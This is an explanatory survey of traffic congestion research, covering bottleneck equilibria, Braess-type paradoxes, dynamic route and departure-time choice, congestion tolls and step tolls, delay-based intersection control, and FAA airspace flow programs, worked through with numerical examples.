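The narrow tunnel keeps some of the northern drivers' queue away from the bridge. Widening it moves that queue to the bridge, where the eastern drivers also have to wait in it. The northern drivers gain nothing, because the bridge still takes two hours to let everyone through. A tunnel can also be too narrow. At 2,000 vehicles an hour, the northern drivers would have to start arriving at 6:30, and their cost would rise to 12.5. The eastern drivers' cost would fall to 5, but the total would again be 60,000.

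Small credits Kuwahara (1990) and Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey (1993) with discovering this effect, on two different road layouts. He classes it as a Braess paradox, in which building or enlarging a road raises total cost, and notes that traffic signals on motorway ramps could be useful because of it. Drivers in the tunnel example have no choice of route, so the extra cost comes entirely from when they depart.

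### One tie can triple everyone's travel time

Route choice causes its own problems on shared roads, even when departure times are fixed, but some results for parallel roads carry over to larger networks. Scarsini and colleagues consider a steady flow from one origin to one destination that does not exceed the network's capacity. On any such network, a planner does best in the long run by repeating the same assignment at every step and never letting a queue form. If several groups of parallel roads follow one another and departures match the capacity of the narrowest group, the total cost is the sum of the groups' costs, both at the optimum and in the worst equilibrium.

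An equilibrium also exists on every network of this kind. The operators can choose in order of priority, as on parallel roads, but each must now reach every junction on its route as early as possible so that nobody behind can overtake it.

The worst equilibrium, however, can be bad even when all the roads are short. In one of their examples, two operators set out at every step, and each road lets out one vehicle per step. A vehicle can go through junction A or junction B, and either route takes one step if the roads are empty. That step is spent on the second half of the route through A and on the first half of the route through B. A connecting road from A to B takes no time, so a vehicle that uses it can skip both slow halves.

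The planner sends one operator through A and one through B at every step, for a total of 2 steps per generation. The table shows the worst equilibrium.

| Generation | First operator | Second operator | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | connecting road, 0 | connecting road, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | connecting road, 1 | through B, 2 | 3 |
| 3 | connecting road, 2 | through A, 3 | 5 |
| 4 | through B, 2 | connecting road, 3 | 5 |
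| 5 and later | through A, 3 | through B, 3 | 6 |

The first generation does better than the planner's, but leaves a vehicle waiting on the road to A. By the fifth generation nobody uses the connecting road any more, yet every operator still queues for two steps. If the connecting road had never opened, the total would have stayed at 2. Closing it in the fifth generation would leave the queues unchanged.

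The second operator of the first generation could have prevented all this without delaying itself, because it needs one step whether it queues on the road to A or drives to B instead. If it goes through B, and later operators break their own ties in a similar way, every later generation needs only 2 steps. The game therefore has one equilibrium that matches the optimum in the long run and another that needs three times as many steps.

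Equilibria can be more inefficient on larger networks. For every even number n, Scarsini and colleagues prove that there is a network with n junctions, counting the origin and the destination, whose worst equilibrium is n − 1 times as bad as the optimum and whose best equilibrium is optimal. The example has four junctions and a ratio of 3, and with twenty junctions the ratio can be 19. Good and bad equilibria coexist because vehicles are indivisible. With negligibly small drivers, the equilibrium is unique but can still be inefficient. Scarsini and colleagues also give an example with such drivers in which the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of roads.

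In another of their examples, making a road slower helps. Three operators set out at every step. One road leads straight to the destination in one step. Another leads to a junction in no time, and from there two roads lead on, one taking no time and the other one step. In one equilibrium, the first three operators need 0, 1 and 1 steps, but each later group needs 1, 1 and 2, because one operator too many takes the fast road at the start and the resulting queue never clears. If the fast road took one step, everyone would need exactly one step. A single vehicle already waiting on the fast road at the start would have the same effect.

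### Changing route on the way

The operators in these games choose their whole route when they set out, whereas a driver with a navigation app can reconsider at every junction. In the equilibria that Scarsini and colleagues construct, reconsidering would not help. Operators with higher priority reach every junction first, and those with lower priority can't cause any delay, so any route an operator could switch to on the way was also available at the start, and was no faster then.

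The chance to revise can nevertheless create new equilibria, because operators can react to what they see. Suppose a lorry can enter a port through the north gate in 20 minutes or the south gate in 30. A van will reach either gate just ahead of the lorry and takes equally long through both. If both vehicles use the same gate, the lorry waits another 20 minutes.

If both drivers choose in advance, the lorry avoids the van. It takes 30 minutes through the south gate if the van has chosen north, and 20 minutes through the north gate if the van has chosen south. But if the van's driver can see which way the lorry goes before choosing, they might always follow it, perhaps assuming that lorry drivers know the port. The lorry then needs 40 minutes through the north gate and 50 through the south, so it goes north. This is an equilibrium, since the van loses nothing by following the lorry and the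 lorry can't do better. If both drivers chose in advance, both going north would not be an equilibrium, because the lorry could save 10 minutes by switching to the south gate.

The van could just as well always pick the other gate, and the lorry would then need only 20 minutes. Adaptive play therefore widens the range of equilibria, but doesn't make traffic better or worse in general. Where an operator is indifferent, theory gives little guidance on which equilibrium to expect. Neither driver can change their departure time here, so only the choice of route matters.

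### Computing an equilibrium with both choices

Drivers' choices of both route and departure time can be worked out by hand on two or three parallel roads. But the number of cases to check grows quickly with the number of bottlenecks, and computer methods for large networks often stop some way from a true equilibrium. *Queue Replacement Approach to Dynamic User Equilibrium Assignment* (Sakai, Akamatsu and Satsukawa, 2025) shows how to get exact answers on many networks by solving two linear programs.

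They describe each trip by its arrival time t at the destination. This helps because in equilibrium, drivers who arrive together also pass any junction they share at the same moment. Let π_i(t) be the travel time from junction i for someone who arrives at t. A road from i to j takes c_ij to drive when empty and has a queueing delay of w_ij(t) for that driver. Drivers have no reason to change route if

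π_i(t) = c_ij + w_ij(t) + π_j(t)

on every road in use, and if the right-hand side is at least as large on every unused road. They have no reason to change departure time if

π_i(t) + (schedule cost of arriving at t) = ρ_i

for every arrival time that drivers from i choose, and if no other arrival time costs less. Here ρ_i is the equilibrium cost of a trip from i, and all costs are in minutes of travel time.

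Both conditions are simple once the queues are known. The rule for how queues grow and shrink is harder, because it links the flow on a road to the rate at which waits are changing there and further along. The first linear program leaves this rule out and finds the flows with the lowest total driving and schedule cost, subject only to each road's capacity limit. Every linear program has a dual, whose solution assigns a value to each limit. The value for a road's capacity at time t serves as a candidate for the queueing delay there.

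The second linear program keeps these candidate delays fixed, restores the true queueing rule and solves for flows consistent with both. Sakai and colleagues prove that the candidate delays are the equilibrium delays if and only if this program has a solution with a value of zero. The value measures how far the flows are from satisfying all the conditions, so a nonzero value shows that the answer is only approximate.

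The tunnel and bridge illustrate this, with lateness now allowed at a cost of 20 an hour. Suppose the tunnel passes 750 vehicles an hour, and 1,500 northern and 2,250 eastern drivers all want to arrive at 9:00. The first program fills the tunnel for two hours and leaves 2,250 places an hour on the bridge, so the eastern drivers need one hour. By the single-bottleneck formula, a northern trip costs 8 and an eastern trip 4. The candidate delays for a 9:00 arrival are 24 minutes at the tunnel and 24 at the bridge.

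The second program has to find flows that produce these delays. The eastern drivers arrive between 8:12 and 9:12. Before 9:00 the queue at the bridge is growing, so northern drivers who leave the tunnel a minute apart arrive two minutes apart. They take up 375 places an hour on the bridge, which leaves 2,625 for the eastern drivers. After 9:00 the queue shrinks quickly and northern drivers arrive at 2,250 an hour, which leaves 750. Over the hour, exactly 2,250 eastern drivers arrive, so the candidate delays are correct.

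If the tunnel passed 1,100 vehicles an hour, the same calculation would give a northern flow across the bridge of 3,300 vehicles an hour after 9:00. That exceeds the bridge's capacity, so the eastern flow would have to be −300, which is impossible. No possible flows match the candidate delays exactly, so the value of the second program is above zero. The queue at the bridge would actually shrink more slowly than in the first program.

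Sakai and colleagues give a simple condition that rules this out if the solution of the first program also has a certain regular form. At each junction where traffic flows in from other roads, the cost of lateness relative to travel, γ/α, must be less than the ratio of outgoing to incoming capacity, minus 1, counting only roads in use. For the bridge, γ/α is 2 and the limit is 3 with the smaller tunnel and about 1.7 with the larger one, so only the smaller tunnel meets the condition. An answer that fails the condition can still pass the full check.

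A strict deadline is like an unlimited cost of lateness, which is why the paradox could appear in the first version of this example. When both answers pass the check, widening the tunnel can't raise total cost on this small network.

The method also works on larger networks. Sakai and colleagues tested it on two standard networks, Sioux Falls with 76 roads and Eastern Massachusetts with 258, after scaling down the road capacities to suit traffic with a single destination. The final value was below one millionth on both. On a smaller network with 18 roads, the answer was exact when lateness cost 0.6 times as much as travel, but the value rose to 86.3 when they doubled the cost of lateness. The errors affected only a few roads or short periods, so the result could still serve as a starting point for other methods.

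The main restrictions are that all drivers must have the same destination, preferred arrival time and costs, though they can start from different places. Queues also take up no space, so they can't block a junction further back.

On parallel roads, drivers use each route in the numbers a planner would choose, but the method does not show that this holds on a large network. The first program is the planner's problem only in special cases, such as when each origin has a single route in use at any time. In other cases, drivers who arrive together could pass the same junction at different times if there were no queues, and the program does not allow for that.

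### Why two drivers may never settle

Computing an equilibrium doesn't show that drivers would reach it. When each slot was a separate resource, every switch that helped an operator also lowered the potential function, so the switching had to stop. This argument fails when a queue carries over from one moment to the next, because a driver who gets in first delays those behind without sharing that delay.

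Suppose two drivers, Ann and Ben, want to pass a bottleneck at 9:00, and it lets one vehicle through every 10 minutes. They choose departure times in whole minutes and can't pick the same one. As usual, each minute early counts as 0.5 minutes of travel time, and each minute late counts as 2.

Ann plans to leave at 9:00. Ben's best response is to leave at 8:59 and get in front, at a cost of only 0.5. Ann would now wait 9 minutes and arrive 9 minutes late, so she switches to 8:58. Ben responds with 8:57, and they continue until Ann leaves at 8:52. Getting in front of her would now cost Ben 4.5, whereas leaving at 9:02 costs 4, so he goes second. Ann then has no reason to leave so early and moves back to 9:00. Ben moves to 8:59, and the cycle starts again.

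Every move in the cycle lowers the cost of the driver who makes it. The game therefore has no potential function, because the function would have to fall at every step and still return to its starting value. The game has no pure equilibrium either. If the driver in front leaves at 9:00, the other will overtake. If they leave a minute apart by 9:00, the second driver can leave later and still arrive at the same time.

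Satsukawa and colleagues deal with this by accepting an approximate equilibrium, in which no driver can gain more than a small amount ε by changing departure time. They prove that one always exists if ε is at least

(1 + γ/α) × (time the bottleneck needs to pass one vehicle).

For Ann and Ben this is 30 minutes, which is too loose to be useful, but on a road that passes 3,000 vehicles an hour it is 3.6 seconds. The approximate equilibrium closely resembles the one in the standard bottleneck model, and the two become identical as the vehicles become smaller and more numerous.

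### Reaching equilibrium in the right order

Satsukawa and colleagues also ask whether drivers can reach this equilibrium by changing their departure times one driver at a time. They assume that a driver predicts the cost of a new departure time from the current costs of drivers who leave around then, without accounting for the effect of their own move. Under this rule, Ann and Ben would settle on 8:52 and 9:02, because each would have a cost of 4 and expect the same cost at any time in between.

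With this assumption, at least one sequence of improving moves leads to the equilibrium from any starting point. This is weaker than Rosenthal's result, that every such sequence ends in an equilibrium. Satsukawa and colleagues say they could not prove even this weaker result for drivers who correctly predict the effect of their own moves.

The sequence of moves starts with the first driver of the peak, who moves to the first departure time of the equilibrium. The second driver then moves to the second departure time, and so on. This works because a queue delays only those further back, so later moves don't affect drivers already in place. It fails if one of those drivers moves again or if someone from further back cuts in ahead of them.

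Drivers who change at random are unlikely to follow this order. Satsukawa and colleagues therefore design a rule that enforces it by holding drivers in place once their cost matches the first driver's. If the rest can't match it, the rule releases everyone and tries a different time for the first driver. They prove that this rule always reaches the equilibrium, but it requires someone who can see the whole peak. They describe it as a simple construction that is not meant to be realistic.

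A simulation of the rule used 101 drivers, one of whom could change on each simulated day. The snapshots of the process ran to day 900 when the first driver started at the right time. When the first driver started at the wrong time, they ran to day 248,800, or about 680 years, partly because the simulation allowed 10,000 unsuccessful changes before it adjusted that driver's time.

Under more natural rules, traffic has mostly failed to settle. It never does in several studies that Satsukawa and colleagues cite, where drivers simply move to better departure times. One exception is a 2021 rule by Wen-Long Jin, under which drivers can only move to the next earlier or later time and never leave the hours of the equilibrium peak. If traffic starts within those hours and close enough to the equilibrium, it reaches that equilibrium. Satsukawa and colleagues suggest that the limits on movement explain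 the difference, because they keep the start of the peak in place and stop drivers from jumping in from distant departure times.

### Drivers with different costs

All of these drivers are identical, which could be why their behaviour doesn't settle. In equilibrium, identical drivers do equally well whenever they travel during the peak, so none of them has a reason to keep to a particular time. Bar-Gera and colleagues expected an equilibrium to be more stable if each driver had a single best time.

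In their model, the drivers who mind arriving early the least mind arriving late the most. This could happen if people differ mainly in how much they value time at home. The model has exactly one equilibrium, in which drivers arrive in a fixed order, starting with those who mind arriving early the least. In an example with 600 drivers and a capacity of 300 an hour, the peak starts about 95 minutes before the preferred arrival time and ends about 25 minutes after it.

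The equilibrium is still unstable. The drivers in this model make small changes and keep their order, so leaving earlier only lengthens their wait. Suppose the wait is longer than in equilibrium for some arrival times, and the excess peaks at 5 minutes for arrivals at 8:30. Just before 8:30 the excess is still growing, so drivers who arrive then leave home earlier, and the excess at 8:30 can't shrink. The same reasoning works in reverse if the wait is too short, so the largest gap between the actual and equilibrium queues never gets smaller.

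The proof does not cover drivers who compare widely separated departure times or who change their order. Jin's rule also uses only small moves, but it applies to identical drivers, and Bar-Gera and colleagues note that many plausible rules for identical drivers fall outside their theorem. Traffic can also settle if drivers ignore small savings, though possibly far from the equilibrium.

Real traffic is fairly steady from day to day, after accounting for the day of the week, the season and accidents. Bar-Gera and colleagues cite several studies that show this and call the contrast with the theory "especially puzzling". Their result makes it less likely that the assumption of identical drivers explains the contrast. The bottleneck model may leave out something that steadies traffic, or drivers may not adjust in the ways theorists have modelled.

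### Is timing or route choice the problem?

The studies by Satsukawa and colleagues and by Bar-Gera and colleagues each cover a single road, so the instability they describe comes from timing alone. Route choice with fixed departure times is more stable in some networks. Satsukawa and colleagues cite a 2006 proof by Richard Mounce that drivers who switch towards quicker routes reach equilibrium from any initial choice of routes if each route has only one bottleneck. The proof requires travel times to respond to traffic in a regular way, a condition that can fail even on simple networks with one origin and one destination. In 2019, Satsukawa, Wada and Iryo proved convergence on a class of networks that includes routes with several bottlenecks, using an argument based on the order of drivers.

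Scarsini and colleagues describe a different problem. Their operators choose only routes and do reach an equilibrium, but it may be an inefficient one.

None of these stability results covers drivers who can change both route and departure time. A single road is the simplest network, so a rule that fails there can't be guaranteed to work on every network. A detour might help traffic settle on particular networks, for instance by limiting how long a queue can grow, but nobody in this literature has proved whether it does. Sakai and colleagues compute equilibria with both choices but don't model how drivers would reach them, and Satsukawa and colleagues leave the stability of such networks to future research.

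## How do tolls and imposed delays change the choice?

Queues spread drivers over the peak and between roads, but the time spent in them benefits nobody. A toll gives drivers a similar reason to change departure time or route, and somebody receives the money. Below, a driver's private cost includes any toll, but total cost excludes tolls because they only transfer money between people.

### A toll that replaces the queue

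In the earlier single-road example, 6,000 drivers want to arrive at 9:00, the bottleneck passes 3,000 an hour, and every trip costs 8. Suppose the road authority charges each driver a toll equal to what the wait for that arrival time used to cost. The toll is zero at 7:24, rises by 5 an hour to 8 at 9:00, and then falls by 20 an hour to zero at 9:24.

| Arrives | Left home before the toll | Leaves home now | Toll | Schedule cost | Private cost |
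|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:24 | 7:24 | 7:24 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 8:12 | 7:48 | 8:12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 9:00 | 8:12 | 9:00 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 9:12 | 8:48 | 9:12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 9:24 | 9:24 | 9:24 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The toll and the schedule cost add up to 8 at every minute of the peak, so no driver can gain by switching to another. If a queue formed, drivers in it would wait as well as pay, and some would move to a time without a queue. The toll therefore gives self-interested drivers a reason to keep to the planner's timetable without a queue.

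The authority collects 24,000 in tolls, the same amount that drivers used to lose by queueing. Until it returns some of this money, drivers are exactly as well off as they were with the queue. Refunding it equally would give each driver 4. Small points out that a casual observer might see the empty road and conclude that it no longer needs a toll.

To set the toll, the authority needs to know the capacity, the number of drivers, and their costs of being early and late. It doesn't need the value of travel time, α, unless it sets the toll by measuring the existing waits and converting them into money.

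With two roads, each has its own toll. If the 6,000 drivers can also use the detour that takes 20 minutes longer, the toll at 9:00 is 6.44 on the direct road and 3.11 on the detour. The difference of 3.33 equals the cost of the extra driving, so drivers have no reason to change roads. Arnott and colleagues found that the best time-varying toll removes the queues on parallel routes without changing how many drivers use each, because that split was already efficient. Sakai and colleagues prove that in networks with many bottlenecks, a toll equal to the equilibrium queueing delay at each one raises nobody's cost.

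In the bottleneck model, a toll can remove all delay while leaving private costs unchanged. According to Yu, van den Berg and Verhoef (2025), in *Preference heterogeneity in a dynamic flow congestion model*, most other congestion models do not allow this, so tolls do less good in them.

### Drivers who differ

When drivers have different costs, the toll can also change who travels when. In the earlier example with 3,000 commuters and 3,000 business travellers, the best toll moves business travellers from the edges of the peak to the middle, and commuters the other way. A business traveller's private cost falls from 16 to 12, but a commuter's rises from 6.67 to 8. The toll raises 30,000, or 5 per driver, so refunding it equally would leave both groups better off.

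The authority can't set this toll by matching it to the old queueing delays, because different drivers now travel in the middle of the peak. It has to know how much each group minds being early or late.

If drivers differ only in their value of time, a toll leaves those with low values worse off and those with high values better off (van den Berg and Verhoef, 2011, *Congestion tolling in the bottleneck model with heterogeneous values of time*). But when schedule costs vary too, a majority of drivers can gain even if the authority keeps the revenue (van den Berg and Verhoef, 2011, *Winning or losing from dynamic bottleneck congestion pricing?*). An earlier version of that paper, *Why Congestion Tolling could be Good for the Consumer* (2010), finds that the biggest losers are drivers with an average cost of earliness and a value of travel time only slightly above that cost. These drivers don't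 mind queueing much, so without a toll they can travel close to their preferred time.

### Uniform and step tolls

Most real tolls are the same all day or change only a few times. A uniform toll on a single road doesn't change when the 6,000 drivers travel if they all have to make the trip, because they pay the same at any time. A step toll applies only during the middle of the peak, so drivers can avoid it by travelling earlier or later.

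In the example, the best single step is a toll of 4. How well it works depends on what drivers do near the end of the charging period, when a short wait would save them the toll. In the version by Arnott and colleagues, the toll runs from about 8:15 to 9:11, and the last 800 drivers all set off together to reach the bottleneck as the toll ends. In a 1994 version by Chen-Hsiu Laih, drivers can wait beside the road without blocking those who pay. *Step tolling with bottleneck queuing congestion* compares these two versions and adds a third, in which drivers slow down or stop in front of the toll point until the toll drops, as some do in practice. In the example, this would leave the bottleneck unused for 8 minutes.

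| Toll on the single road | Private cost per driver | Revenue | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 0 | 48,000 |
| Uniform toll of 4 | 12.00 | 24,000 | 48,000 |
| Step of 4, last drivers set off together | 7.73 | 11,200 | 35,200 |
| Step of 4, drivers wait beside the road | 8.00 | 12,000 | 36,000 |
| Step of 4, drivers block the road | 8.53 | 13,600 | 37,600 |
| Minute by minute | 8.00 | 24,000 | 24,000 |

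Even when drivers block the road, a one-step toll achieves 43 per cent of the possible saving. Whether drivers gain or lose before any refund depends on how they behave in those last few minutes. More steps bring the toll closer to the ideal. With m steps, Laih's version removes m/(m + 1) of the queueing, so three steps remove three quarters of it. *Step-tolling with price-sensitive demand* (Van den Berg, 2012) finds that additional steps also make drivers better off.

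Once there is a detour, a uniform toll affects drivers' choices because they can avoid it by changing roads. The best uniform toll is 1.67 on the direct road, half the cost of the extra driving. To set it, the authority only needs to know how much longer the detour takes and what that time is worth to drivers. In the table, the step tolls apply on both roads, with an extra uniform charge of 1.14 on the direct road.

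| Toll | Drivers on the detour | Private cost per driver | Total cost | Share of possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,167 | 6.44 | 38,667 | 0% |
| Uniform | 1,583 | 7.56 | 37,972 | 4% |
| Step | 1,432 | 7.02 | 29,186 | 55% |
| Minute by minute | 1,167 | 6.44 | 21,278 | 100% |

Arnott and colleagues report the same pattern for parallel routes in general. Uniform and step tolls change route use only slightly, but step tolls usually save much more because they change departure times. The extra uniform charge corrects the split between the roads. Bernstein and El Sanhouri (1994), in *A note on "departure time and route choice for the morning commute"*, showed that Arnott and colleagues' formula for this charge was wrong, because the charge depends on the costs of being early and late as well as on the value of travel time. In this example the charge matters little, because the step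 tolls alone would achieve 53 per cent of the possible saving.

A badly chosen step in a toll can move the peak rather than flatten it. In 1975 Singapore began charging cars to enter its centre during the morning rush hour. So many drivers changed their travel time that the busiest half hour moved from 8:00 to 10:15 and had only 7 per cent less traffic than the old one, according to Regulation's *Getting Downtown* (1981). Others drove around the charging zone and congested the free roads there. The charge was too high for the old rush hour, and travel just outside the charged hours and zone was free.

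### When one road stays free

Road authorities often toll one road and leave another free, partly because the public accepts a toll more easily if there is a way to avoid it. *Congestion Pricing with an Untolled Alternative* (Bernstein and El Sanhouri, 1994) shows that leaving one road free has a disadvantage when drivers choose their departure time as well as their route. This disadvantage does not appear in a static model, because route choice there depends only on the difference between the two tolls.

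If the authority puts the minute-by-minute toll on the direct road only, private costs don't change, so 1,167 drivers still take the detour, where the queue remains. Total cost falls to 23,093, a reduction equal to 90 per cent of the possible saving.

However, the split between the roads is now wrong. One more driver on the direct road would add 6.44 to total cost, but one more on the detour would add 9.56, because the detour still has a queue. Ideally, 700 drivers would take the detour. To attract the other 467 to the direct road, the authority would have to lower its toll by 1.87 at every minute, and so pay people to drive there at the edges of the peak. Bernstein and El Sanhouri prove that no toll of zero or more can achieve the best split, and that adding a positive uniform charge makes matters worse.

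With the payments, everyone's private cost would fall from 6.44 to 5.20, and total cost would be 22,367. The authority would still take in 8,833 more than it paid out. *Peak-Load Pricing of a Transportation Route with an Unpriced Substitute* (Braid, 1996) also studies a tolled road beside a free one. If both roads took equally long when empty, the best toll would average zero, because the payments at the edges of the peak would cancel the charges in the middle.

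A step toll on one road can leave too many or too few drivers on the direct road. With 6,000 drivers, it would leave about 40 too many. With more than about 6,700, it would leave too few, which is the case Bernstein and El Sanhouri emphasise.

Partial tolling is simpler when the bottlenecks follow one another along a single road into a city. *Queue replacement principle for corridor problems with heterogeneous commuters* (2022) shows that, under certain conditions, tolling some of the bottlenecks removes their queues without changing the other queues or anyone's private cost.

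### When a flat toll is nearly enough

The poor result for uniform tolls depends on everyone wanting to arrive at the same time. A uniform toll does much better in the earlier case, where the 6,000 drivers' preferred arrival times are spread evenly over 90 minutes.

Without a toll, drivers queue for up to 20 minutes on the direct road. A flat toll of 3.33 makes the direct road, even when empty, as expensive as the detour, so nobody is willing to queue. If enough drivers stay to fill the direct road, 1,500 take the detour and everyone arrives on time.

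| Toll on the direct road | Drivers on the detour | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 875 | 16,875 |
| Flat toll of 3.33 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Best varying toll | 875 | 3,958 |

The flat toll achieves 92 per cent of the possible saving, compared with 4 per cent when everyone wanted to arrive at 9:00. It sends more drivers on the detour. The varying toll keeps 625 of those drivers on the direct road, at slightly inconvenient times. Before any refund, drivers at the edges of the peak lose and nobody gains. An equal refund to all 6,000 drivers, including those on the detour, would leave nobody worse off than without the toll.

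Jalota and colleagues analyse this situation in general, with public transport in place of the detour. Their N travellers want to cross a bottleneck at an even rate λ, which exceeds its capacity s. Public transport always gets them there on time, and costs Δ more than a car trip without a queue. They compare the flat toll that raises the most revenue with the best varying tolls, and prove these bounds, in which δ is again βγ/(β + γ):

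- If Δ is below δN/(λ − s), the flat toll raises at least 2/(3 − s/λ) of the highest possible revenue, which is always more than two thirds.
- If Δ is above δN/(λ − s) + 2δN/s, it raises at least two thirds.
- For values of Δ in between, it raises at least half.
- If Δ is at most δN/s, total cost is at most twice the minimum.

The condition in the last bound means that public transport is good enough for someone to consider it even without a toll. If it isn't, everyone may keep driving despite the flat toll, leaving the whole queue in place. If an uncongested car trip costs nothing, total cost can then be 1 + 1/(1 − s/λ) times the minimum. This ratio is 13 in the earlier case where preferred times were spread over 110 minutes.

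Setting a flat toll also takes less information. Jalota and colleagues prove that a single toll, fixed before anyone knows the day's traffic or capacity, raises at least half the expected revenue of a toll that adjusts to both. A toll of half of Δ guarantees this, so the authority only needs to know how much worse public transport is than an uncongested drive.

They also apply their models to the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland, where most cars pay a flat $8.50 in the morning peak, and to central Manhattan, where they pay $9. The Manhattan model allows traffic flow to fall when too many cars are in the area, and the revenue guarantee of one half no longer holds there. For the public transport costs they consider realistic, the best flat toll loses at most 10 per cent of the possible revenue on the bridge and 20 per cent in Manhattan. Total cost is up to 25 per cent above the minimum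 on the bridge and up to 8 per cent in Manhattan.

In the model, the tolls actually in use raise about 97 per cent of the maximum revenue and keep total cost less than 1 per cent above the minimum. But this calculation sets discomfort on public transport at the level where the actual toll is the model's best flat toll. It therefore assumes that the authorities have set the right flat toll, and doesn't test whether they have.

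### Delays instead of money

*Designing Non-monetary Intersection Control Mechanisms for Efficient Selfish Routing* (Saltan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to influence route choice without charging anyone. It applies to automated intersections, where each approaching vehicle sends a request and a roadside computer decides when it may cross, usually in order of request. A central planner changes the recorded time of each request according to the vehicle's route. A later time lengthens the wait and makes that route less attractive, and an earlier time does the opposite.

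In this model, a vehicle on path p takes c_v(f_v) + u_v^p to cross intersection v, where f_v is the traffic there and u_v^p is the planner's adjustment. Because the adjustment is a constant for everyone on the same path, the game still has a potential function, and all equilibria under a given set of adjustments have the same total cost. The planner looks for the adjustments that minimize this cost, including the delays it imposes.

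Unlike a toll, which transfers money to someone else, an imposed delay is a real loss. On Pigou's two roads, a 30-minute delay on the narrow road would lead half the drivers to take the wide one. Those on the narrow road would then drive for 30 minutes and wait for 30, so everyone would still take an hour.

Delays work best on a route that nobody should use. Saltan and colleagues test this on a network like the one where a connecting road led drivers to a worse equilibrium. Without intervention, 17 per cent of drivers use the connecting road in one version and 31 per cent in another. With a delay of 0.2 at each of the road's two intersections, all drivers avoid it. Since nobody then incurs the delay, total cost falls to the optimum, from 2 to 1.87 in one version and from 2 to 1.69 in the other.

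They also test the mechanism on the Sioux Falls network, which has 24 intersections. Delays of up to 30 seconds per intersection close 40.1 per cent of the gap between the equilibrium and the optimum, and delays of up to two minutes close 68.2 per cent. The gap is small, so even the longer delays reduce total travel time by only about 2.5 per cent, from 8.04 to 7.84 million minutes. Both network tests use only delays. Saltan and colleagues also tried earlier crossing times at one simulated intersection, where moving requests by up to 10 seconds in either direction shifted the average crossing time by a roughly constant amount, as the model assumes.

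The planner needs to know how traffic affects travel time on every road and at every intersection, and which route each vehicle is taking. It can reconstruct a vehicle's route so far from earlier requests, but it can't distinguish two vehicles that have come the same way unless they truthfully report where they are going next. Computing the delays for Sioux Falls took about two days, though the planner can do this in advance.

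The model has no departure times, so the mechanism rewards only rerouting. Delays would be a poor substitute for a time-varying toll because, in the best timetable for the single road, drivers arrive at every minute of the peak, so each delay would hold somebody up. If the authority replaced the toll with an equivalent delay, the driver who arrives at 9:00 would again wait 48 minutes, and total cost would return to 48,000.

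## How do airlines and vehicle fleets choose between a longer route and a delay?

An operator with many vehicles bears part of the delay it causes, because some of the vehicles it holds up are its own. It can therefore gain from a detour when a lone driver would stay in the queue. In the earlier example with fixed departure times and a 12-minute detour, a driver who joins the queue at minute 10 waits 5 minutes and adds a combined 65 minutes to the waits of the drivers behind. Suppose the driver is in a company van, and the company also owns a fifth of the vehicles behind. Its other vehicles would then bear 13 of those 65 minutes. Sending the van on the detour would save the company 18 minutes of queueing, including the van's own 5, for 12 minutes of extra driving. The company would reroute the van if it owned more than about 11 per cent of the vehicles behind.

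### Two companies at one bottleneck

A company that changes its departure times may gain partly at a rival's expense. Suppose 6,000 vans are due at 9:00 and must pass a bottleneck that lets through 3,000 an hour. As before, an hour on the road costs 10, an hour early 5 and an hour late 20. A single company that owned all the vans would use the planner's timetable, in which they arrive between 7:24 and 9:24 and never queue. Moving the first van to 9:00 would save 8 on that van, but it would delay each of the 1,200 vans scheduled after 9:00 by 1.2 seconds. The extra queueing and lateness would cost 0.01 per van, or 12 in total.

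Suppose two companies own 3,000 vans each, and their vans alternate in this timetable. The company with the first van still saves 8 by moving it to 9:00 but bears only 6 of the 12, so it gains 2 and its rival loses 6.

No other division of the timetable works with these numbers. The company with the first van must have at least 800 of the 1,200 places after 9:00, or it would gain by moving that van. Its rival then has at most 400 of those places, so moving one of its own vans to 9:00 would cost it at most 4. The rival must put at least 2,600 of its 3,000 vans before 9:00, where only 2,400 places cost 4 or less. At least 200 of its vans are therefore in places that cost more than 4, and it would gain by moving any one of them to 9:00.

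Hugo Silva, Robin Lindsey and colleagues proved in 2017 that a bottleneck game between large operators may have no pure equilibrium, with or without a queue. Ann and Ben, the two drivers who kept overtaking each other, had a similar problem, but theirs shrinks as each vehicle becomes smaller relative to the traffic. Using smaller vans would not help the two companies, because their incentives depend on their shares of the traffic.

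### Airspace Flow Programs

Airlines make this choice under an authority's rules. When storms or heavy traffic limit how many aircraft can cross a region, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can declare a flow-constrained area and ration entry slots. The agency prefers ground delay, holding an aircraft at its departure airport, because waiting in the air costs much more.

Until 2006, the FAA dealt with such regions partly through delay programs for individual airports. Kim and Hansen (2015), in *Some insights into a sequential resource allocation mechanism*, point out that these could delay flights to an airport even if their routes avoided the bad weather. The Airspace Flow Program, introduced that year, covers only flights that plan to cross the constrained area. It gives each one a later departure time on its original route, in scheduled order. The airline can accept the delay,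 cancel the flight or, if traffic managers approve, send it around the area. When a flight gives up its slot, later flights move up.

In this program, the FAA sets the delays without knowing which flights have a good detour. Airlines then reroute some flights, and the FAA has to revise the schedule.

### Listing routes in advance

The Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP), in operation since 2014, combines these steps. For each flight, the airline can list several routes and give each a relative cost, measured in minutes of ground delay. Estes and Ball (2019), in *Alternative Resource Allocation Mechanisms for the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)*, describe how the program uses these lists. It takes flights in the order they would reach the first constrained area. For each route on a flight's list, it finds the earliest free slot and adds the resulting ground delay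 to the route's cost. It then assigns the flight the route with the lowest total.

In the example, a flight can avoid the area by flying 10 minutes longer, and a minute in the air costs as much as two minutes on the ground. The detour therefore has a relative cost of 20, the same as a 20-minute delay on the ground. The table adds a third route, which is shorter but crosses another constrained area, and uses some assumed delays.

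| Route | Extra minutes in the air | Route cost | Ground delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Through another constrained area | 6 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Around both areas | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The flight goes around both areas. This detour adds 10 minutes of flying, and the flight takes it only if the wait for the direct route exceeds 20 minutes, twice the extra flying time. If the wait were only 18 minutes, the flight would wait and fly direct, even though it would arrive 8 minutes later than by the detour.

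The rule assumes that every minute of ground delay costs the same. A 40-minute delay might be far more than twice as bad for an airline as a 20-minute one, perhaps because passengers would miss their connections, but the airline has no way to indicate this in the program.

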